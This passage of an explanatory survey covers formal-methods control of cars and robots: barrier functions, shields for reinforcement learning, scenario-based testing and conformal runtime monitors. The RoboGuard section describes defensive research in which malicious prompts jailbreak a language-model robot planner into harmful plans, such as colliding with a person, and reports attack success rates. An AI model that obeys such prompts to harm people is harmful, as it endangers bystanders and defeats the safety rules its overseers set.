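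The three dimensions were the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. With a spacing of 0.5, the grid had about 1.2 million points. Computing the abstraction took 70 hours and synthesis took another 18. The team used an approximate form of simulation, in which the real state stays within a distance ε of the model's state. They shrank the safe and target regions by ε, so that if the model stayed within the smaller regions, the real car would stay within the original ones.

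Their alternative took less than two minutes. It uses polyhedra, solids with flat faces, to represent whole regions of the state space. The algorithm works backward as in ordinary synthesis, keeping only the states from which some permitted force will work no matter how the car in front behaves. The calculation requires linear equations, but air resistance grows with the square of speed, so the team used a linear approximation and held back some of the available force to cover the error. They proved that the original model could then reproduce any motion of the linear one.

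The grid method is sometimes a better choice than polyhedra. It always finishes and can handle specifications that describe regions with dents or holes, whereas the calculation with polyhedra may never finish and becomes difficult for such regions.

Both controllers met their requirements in CarSim, an industry simulator that models a car with more than 30 continuous variables, and the team also ran them on a radio-controlled car. These tests don't extend the proofs, which cover only the simpler model and allow small violations between the controller's half-second updates. The team also assumed, quite generously, that the car in front would never brake harder than 0.97 m/s² or drive faster than 20 m/s. When they raised these limits to 3 m/s² and 35 m/s, the controller could guarantee safety from a smaller set of states. Braking in an emergency stop can be much harder than either limit.

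### Control barrier functions

For systems with more dimensions, the Frontier team developed a method that needs no cells. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) describe safety with a function h(x) of the system's state x. The state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0, so the controller must keep h(x) from becoming negative.

The system follows the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the controller's command, f describes how the system moves by itself and g describes the effect of the command. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

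ḣ = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x),

where ∇h is the gradient of h and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary, it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀ > 0, it can never drop below h₀e^(−γt), which is always positive. For h to be a control barrier function, some available command must satisfy the condition in every safe state.

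In the cruise-control example, the car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. If D is the distance in meters, v the car's speed and w the speed of the car in front, then h = D − 1.8v. This changes at the rate ḣ = w − v − 1.8a, where a is the car's acceleration. The barrier condition becomes

a ≤ (w − v + γ(D − 1.8v)) / 1.8.

For a car driving at 20 m/s behind one at 15 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

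| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 14 | 5.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 4 | −0.6 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 36 m | 0 | −2.8 m/s² (firm braking) |

At each instant, the controller solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem that balances the driver's chosen speed against control effort. The safety condition is a hard constraint and the chosen speed is a soft one, so the car slows down when the two conflict. Because the safety condition is linear in u, a computer can solve the problem very quickly. Related controllers have run at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on a walking robot and scale-model cars.

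In the cruise-control simulation, the car started at 18 m/s, 150 meters behind a car driving at 10 m/s. It reached its chosen speed of 22 m/s when the road allowed and otherwise settled at the speed of the car in front. The first version of the controller always kept a safe distance but braked and accelerated harder than the comfort limits allowed. Ames and colleagues derived a new barrier that takes stopping distance into account, so the car starts braking earlier and satisfies all the constraints. They derived it by hand for this problem and left open how to find such barriers for systems in general when the available force is limited.

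The team next combined cruise control with lane keeping. In *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) computed barriers for the two systems operating together and tested the controller in CarSim. The controller can also supervise an existing one whose inner workings are unknown, an idea closely related to the shields used with learned systems.

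The Frontier project also synthesized a controller for a two-legged walking robot. The team's November 2015 slides on CPS-VO describe a 14-dimensional model of the robot, which has too many dimensions for a grid. The researchers synthesized the controller from a much smaller model of the robot's gait, then tested it on the real robot. They called this the first experimental use of formal methods on a two-legged walking robot. The papers on cruise control and barrier functions both credit the team's CPS awards in their acknowledgements.

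### What a barrier leaves out

The same slides rate the team's finite abstraction methods as able to handle complex specifications but not many dimensions, and its barrier functions as able to handle many dimensions, with complex specifications marked "TBD". An ordinary barrier can only require that the system always stay in the safe set, written □(h(x) ≥ 0). It can't express visiting four rooms in turn, returning to a charger infinitely often, or doing one job before another, because its condition depends only on the current state.

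Barriers don't guarantee progress either, since a parked car can satisfy a safety condition forever. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a related problem, in which the optimization can create resting points that the designer didn't want. A system may settle at one of these points, where it stays safe but never reaches its goal.

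One way to combine the approaches is to let a synthesized automaton choose where a robot goes next and use a barrier to keep it away from obstacles on the way. Guaranteeing the whole task also requires a proof that the robot will reach each destination.

Another way is to let the safe set shrink over time, which suits the deadlines in STL. Suppose a robot starts at most 11 meters from a charger and must be within 1 meter of it after 10 seconds. If d is its distance from the charger in meters and t is the time in seconds, the barrier can be h = 11 − t − d. If h stays at or above zero, d is at most 1 when t = 10. At h = 0, the robot must approach at 1 m/s or faster, so the method works only if the robot can always move that fast. It does not work for an "eventually" with no deadline.

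### Rules for every car on the road

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, even if each vehicle has a simple model. Murray and his co-authors avoided this by writing one set of driving rules for all the cars and proving its properties by hand. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) lists an award number from the VeHICaL Frontier project.

The cars move in steps on a grid of roads. At each step, a car chooses an intended action using ten ranked rules, with safety above progress. Cars ahead take their turns before cars behind. If a car's intended lane change conflicts with another car's intended action, the two compare tokens, which count how many steps each has gone without making progress. The car with more tokens has priority, and ID numbers break ties. A car that can't take its intended action must continue straight ahead or brake.

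The safety proof depends on a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops. At the start, every car must be able to do this without a collision. The protocol permits only actions that cause no collision and leave every car with a safe backup plan, so by induction no collision ever occurs, regardless of the amount of traffic.

The proof that every car eventually reaches its destination assumes that traffic is sparse. Otherwise, cars could fill a loop of roads, each waiting for the one in front. If the smallest loop has M grid points outside intersections, the whole network must contain fewer than M − 1 cars. A large city whose smallest loop had 40 such points could have at most 38 cars. Cai and colleagues call this bound conservative.

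They ran 100 simulations on each of three maps, with more cars than the bound allows, and saw no collisions or gridlock. On average, 77% of cars on a straight road reached their destinations within the 250-step run, compared with 36% on a small city map and 43% on a large one. New cars could enter throughout each run, so some had little time to finish. The progress proof doesn't apply to traffic this heavy, so the absence of gridlock was observed in testing rather than proved.

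Both proofs assume that every vehicle follows the protocol, shares its intentions without communication errors, and knows everything relevant about nearby traffic. They also assume that every intersection has traffic lights, no road has more than two lanes in each direction, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. A single human driver who ignores the protocol when changing lanes could leave another car without a safe backup plan. The results therefore apply most naturally to a closed site or a road reserved for automated cars.

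### A robot that changes shape

Kress-Gazit's project on modular robots tested synthesis on hardware that had to sense its surroundings. Daudelin, Jing and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated System for Perception-Driven Autonomy with Modular Robots*, built a robot from 80-millimeter wheeled cubes that join with magnets. A separate module carries cameras and a computer. The paper acknowledges Kress-Gazit's CPS award and a companion award.

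The user writes a task in LTLMoP's restricted English without specifying the robot's shape. To deliver an object to a mailbox, the robot explores whenever it doesn't see the mailbox, drives toward it when it does, and drops the object on arrival.

A library connected the synthesized controller's actions to the hardware. Each entry contained a shape, a movement, a label for what the movement achieved, and the surroundings in which it worked. The library had ten entries for four shapes, called Car, Proboscis, Scorpion and Snake. The perception software classified the area around an object as free, tunnel, high or stairs. If the task called for "drop" and the mailbox was at the top of stairs, the planner searched for an entry that matched both the action and the surroundings. The robot kept its current shape if it could, because moving a single cube took about a minute.

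Daudelin and colleagues demonstrated three tasks in places the robot had not mapped beforehand:

- **Collecting garbage:** The robot explored as a Car, became a Proboscis to pull a spool of wire from between two trash cans, then changed back to deliver it. It also had to find and deliver a soda can.
- **Delivering a circuit board:** The robot explored as a Scorpion and became a Snake to climb some stairs to a mailbox.
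- **Placing a stamp:** The robot explored as a Car and became a Proboscis to reach a target about 25 centimeters up the side of a box.

The robot completed all three tasks, but not reliably. The paper lists the causes of 24 failed attempts at the stamp task: 10 hardware problems, 6 perception errors, 4 human errors, 3 navigation failures and 1 network problem. It doesn't give the number of successful attempts, so the failure rate is unknown.

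None of the listed causes was a logical error in the synthesized controller. Its guarantee covers the order of actions such as "explore" and "drop", and holds only if each action works when the robot attempts it. Climbing and reaching were especially prone to failure because the robot followed preset joint movements without checking the results. If the stairs were taller than the library entry specified, the Snake would probably fail to climb them, even though the controller had chosen the right action. The team proposed sending more information from the hardware back to the planner and adding existing methods for recovering from failures.

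## Using temporal logic to make learned systems safer

Synthesis derives a controller from a specification and produces a proof along with it, whereas training a neural network fits the controller to data and produces no proof. In reinforcement learning, for example, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favors the actions that bring higher rewards. Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that formal verification is only as good as its model, while reinforcement learning can cope with surroundings that nobody has modeled but does not guarantee safety.

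Temporal logic formulas can still help make a learned system safer. Researchers have used them to reward the system during training, block its actions, search for its failures in simulation and warn of failures while it runs.

### Learning in the award records

The abstracts of CPS awards show learning moving closer to the controller over time. In Belta's 2010 project, robots would learn about their surroundings "at a purely discrete level", according to CPS-VO. The results would therefore fit into a finite model, and synthesis would still produce the controller. Topcu's 2015 project was to base its models of human behavior on reinforcement learning, and CPS-VO describes these models as a guide for synthesis from LTL.

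VeHICaL, which began in 2016, set out to combine machine learning with formal methods, and its tools analyze systems that already contain neural networks. Yiannis Kantaros's 2023 award at Washington University in St. Louis (2231257) focuses on learned controllers. CPS-VO's *Formal Methods for Safe, Efficient, and Transferable Learning-enabled Autonomy* describes plans to train these controllers safely on temporal-logic goals, transfer them to new tasks and verify the neural networks inside them. A related award to the University of California, Berkeley (2529645), which runs from 2026 to 2028, concerns safety rules that a learned controller must never break, according to CPS-VO's *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS*.

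Another option is to learn a model of the system and still synthesize the controller from it. Majid Zamani's 2021 award (2039062) uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain each estimate is. According to CPS-VO's *Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis using Gaussian Process Transfer Learning*, the team would split a temporal-logic task into simpler ones and solve those with barrier functions for the estimated system.

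### Turning a formula into a reward

Designers often find it hard to express a complicated task as a reward. *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Belta, 2021) lists this among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on robots. (NSF's National Robotics Initiative, not CPS, funded that project.) Temporal logic offers a systematic way to turn such tasks into rewards.

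In STL, a formula is more than true or false of a given run. It also has a robustness, a number saying by how much the run satisfies or violates it. Fainekos and Pappas helped to develop this measure. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- For a basic statement such as "speed is below 10", robustness is the margin, 10 minus the speed.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
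- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period.
- "Eventually" takes the largest.

For the formula "speed is always below 10" and the readings 8, 9.5 and 7, the margins are 2, 0.5 and 3. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.5. If the middle reading were 11, the robustness would be −1 and the run would violate the formula.

A learner can receive the robustness as its reward at the end of each run. This is more informative than a pass or fail, since a run that exceeds the limit by 1 scores better than one that exceeds it by 5. But the score depends on a single moment, so a car that drives at 9.5 throughout also scores 0.5, although it spends much more time close to the limit.

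For tasks with several stages, the reward can come from an automaton that tracks progress. If a robot must collect a parcel and then deliver it, the automaton needs three states: no parcel, carrying the parcel, and delivered. The robot receives a reward each time the automaton advances. The learner also needs the automaton's current state as an input, because the correct direction in a corridor depends on whether the robot has the parcel.

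Neither kind of reward guarantees that the robot will satisfy the formula, because reinforcement learning maximizes an average. Suppose a fast route earns 100 points on 99 trips out of 100 but ends in a crash on the remaining trip, which earns −1,000. The fast route averages 89 points, so the learner would choose it over a slow route that always earns 80 points and never leads to a crash. A penalty of −2,000 would reverse the choice, but the designer may not know the crash rate in advance, and the learner may have to crash many times to discover it.

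Large penalties can also make learning worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to visit several regions of a 9-by-9 grid without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. The version protected only by large penalties never reached the highest score that other versions achieved.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues, including Topcu, instead proposed a shield, a component that blocks or replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. The software computes the shield from a specification by solving the same kind of game as in synthesis, on a finite abstraction of the surroundings. The solution identifies the states from which the system can always avoid a violation, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system within those states.

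Consider a robot at distance d from a wall with speed v, where v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it may change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. If it brakes as hard as possible, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. The safe states are therefore those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. At d = 4 and v = 2, the robot has three choices:

| New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
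|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Blocks |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Allows |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Allows |

At speed 3, the robot would complete this step without crashing, but it would then be 1 unit from the wall. It could not slow below speed 2, so it would crash on the next step.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works on a controller that has already finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in both cases the shield enforces the specification whenever the abstraction is correct, and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under some behavior the abstraction permits. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it holds however large or opaque the neural network is.

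In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The team's software computed the shield in two seconds. The car learned faster with the shield and never crashed, while a car trained without it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and didn't change the learner's performance.

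Like an ordinary barrier function, a shield of this kind covers only safety requirements, so it can't enforce "eventually reach the charger". It must also stay on after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid the actions the shield was correcting. Somebody also has to supply the abstraction, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside. If a wet floor makes the robot in the wall example brake more slowly than it does in the abstraction, the shield may allow a speed that leads to a crash.

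A shield also cannot guarantee absolute safety when every action carries some risk, because it would have to block them all. Researchers have therefore developed shields that limit the probability of a violation, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues this work.

The CPS program did not fund the original paper on shielded learning, although Topcu co-wrote it. The paper's acknowledgements list the Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA, the Army Research Office, Austrian and German funders, and NSF grant 1617639. That grant came from NSF's Robust Intelligence program, according to co-author Niekum's list of grants.

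### Searching for failures in simulation

Two tools from VeHICaL use formulas to test learned systems. *Scenic* (Fremont, Seshia and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language of the same name for describing scenes. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, with rules for where cars may be and probabilities for details such as their spacing. A computer can generate any number of different scenes from the program.

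VerifAI searches those scenes for failures (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019). The tool picks a scene, runs the whole system in a simulator and calculates the robustness of a temporal-logic formula. Some of its search methods use the result to choose the next scene, moving toward low values until they find a violation. In one test, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search revealed that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

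*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied both tools to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. The formula required the aircraft to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. The aircraft did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 simulated runs, and left the runway in 9.1%.

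The network did badly in the early morning and at runway intersections. On clear afternoons its performance varied erratically, and the team suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared. They then reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run satisfied the formula, which showed that the network, not the steering, had caused the failures.

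After retraining on scenes from Scenic, including extra ones near the crossing, the system satisfied the formula in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though Boeing's prototype was never meant for real use.

Simulated failures are useful only if they also happen in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a real self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy that hesitated while crossing the road. They simulated 1,294 variations and tested seven of them on a track, for a total of 23 runs. Five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 predicted to be safe were safe. Simulation is therefore a good way to choose which expensive track tests to run. A successful simulation doesn't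 prove that the car is safe, however, because the real car's path and timing differed considerably from the simulated ones.

All three VerifAI studies acknowledge funding from VeHICaL's CPS award, DARPA and other sources. Researchers still use Scenic, for instance in *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software.

### Warning of failures during operation

Testing can show that a system fails on 1% of runs, but not whether the current run will fail. A monitor tries to determine this while the system is operating. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), Lindemann, Qin and colleagues built a monitor from a neural network that predicts where the system will go next. Since the network can be wrong, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin.

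The method needs a set of recorded runs that the network did not train on. For each run, the software calculates the robustness that the network predicted and subtracts the robustness that the run actually had. A positive difference means the prediction was too optimistic. The software sorts the n differences from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean "round up". This value, C, is the safety margin. The monitor clears a new run only if its predicted robustness is greater than C.

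With 19 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, p is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so C is the largest of the 19 differences. Suppose the formula sets a minimum altitude for an aircraft and C is 40 meters. The monitor then clears the aircraft only if the network predicts that it will stay more than 40 meters above the minimum.

The chance that the monitor clears a run and the run then violates the formula is at most δ, no matter how poor the network is. A poor network makes C larger, so the monitor clears fewer runs. The bound holds on average over all runs, so the failure rate among runs cleared in especially difficult conditions could be higher than 5%.

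Lindemann and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 meters for the next two seconds. They calculated C from 5,680 runs. In 96 of 100 new runs, the prediction was too optimistic by no more than C, close to the guaranteed 95%, and none of the runs that the monitor judged safe went below 750 meters.

The bound assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so a monitor calibrated in summer could be overconfident in snow. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the method to such changes. In the original paper, Lindemann and Pappas credit CPS award 2038873, the project on learned perception that Matni led.

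### Guarding robots that use language models

Some robots now use a language model as a planner, which turns a user's request into actions such as "go to region 2". Malicious users can write prompts that get around the model's own training against harmful behavior. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a defense called RoboGuard, which Pappas helped to develop. It works as follows:

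1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes safety rules in ordinary English and describes what the robot can do. The rules in the tests were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas.
2. While the robot explores, it builds a map of places and objects. A separate language model applies the rules to the map and writes LTL formulas. If a person is in region 2, it might write □¬goto(region 2), "never go to region 2".
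3. Conventional software checks the planner's proposal against the formulas. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software substitutes behavior that follows the safety formulas.

The model that writes the formulas doesn't receive the user's messages, so a prompt that manipulates the planner doesn't reach that model directly. The formulas also change as the robot gathers more information. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore until a person appeared on its map, then stopped it from approaching.

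In simulation, the most effective of the prompts written without access to RoboGuard produced unsafe behavior in 92.3% of attempts without the guard and 2.3% with it. The guarded rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every harmful plan. Both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the percentages may be quite different with current models.

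Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas. The remaining failures happened because the guard's language model wrote the wrong formulas or left some out. To write the correct ones, it sometimes had to recognize, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. The model did much better when it reasoned step by step before writing. In one set of tests, removing this reasoning raised the rate of unsafe behavior from 4.3% to 12.8%.

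RoboGuard received funding from DARPA, the Army Research Laboratory, an NSF graduate fellowship and TILOS, an NSF-funded AI institute. The paper doesn't credit a CPS award.

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) ranks enforcing temporal-logic rules among the most rigorous defenses for robots controlled by language models. It also describes simpler filters that check each action against fixed rules, which are less general but fast and easy to understand. *MENTOR* (2026) extends shielding from robots to language-model agents that use software tools.

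### Harms that are hard to specify

All these methods need accurate information about the world to apply a formula. A rule such as "always stay at least 2.5 meters from pedestrians" is precise, but a car has to detect a pedestrian before it can apply the rule. On one run in the track tests, the car hit the dummy because its perception software had failed to detect it for at least a second. A shield that relied on the same software would have treated the road as empty and allowed the car to continue. RoboGuard has the same weakness, since a person missing from the robot's map is also missing from the formulas.

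Engineers also cannot easily write a formula for correct perception. Dreossi and colleagues call this "extremely difficult, if not impossible", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. VerifAI avoids the problem by applying its formulas to the behavior of the whole system in a simulator, where the computer knows the position of every object. That information is not available on a real road, but independent sensors can make it less likely that the controller and the shield will miss the same person.

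Other harms are hard to define even with perfect perception. Distance from a runway's centerline is easy to measure, but people disagree about what violates someone's privacy, and whether an action is harmful may depend on what the user intends. RoboGuard uses a language model to make these judgments. The proof then covers the model's interpretation of the rule, which may not be what the designer meant.

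These difficulties matter for a much more ambitious proposal. Seshia, who leads VeHICaL, helped to set out a program for "Verified AI" in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which called for "strong, ideally provable" assurances that AI systems meet mathematical requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he also co-wrote, extends this aim to advanced AI in general. It proposes combining a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. It argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that if AI systems become at least as dangerous, they should meet standards at least as strict. It also argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

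Research on robots and cars gives reasons to doubt that this is feasible for general-purpose AI. Fulton and Platzer point out that accurate physical models are expensive to build and often too complex to verify. Dreossi and colleagues, including Seshia himself, note that a designer may not even know how many people and vehicles will be around a self-driving car, let alone what they intend to do. A model of everything that a general-purpose AI system might affect would be far harder to build. Better verifiers wouldn't solve this problem, because a proof's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model and specification.

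The proposal, however, requires only enough evidence to justify high confidence, not absolute certainty, and a probabilistic bound like the one from conformal prediction could be part of that evidence. Developers could also start with narrow systems whose dangers are measurable. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) favors building separate safeguards around the learned model, a more modest goal than proving the model itself safe.

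The argument about who should bear the burden of proof does not depend on whether a proof is currently possible. A regulator could accept the argument and conclude that some systems should not yet operate. But applying the burden of proof strictly might exclude most general-purpose AI systems above the threshold, since nobody has written an adequate specification for them.
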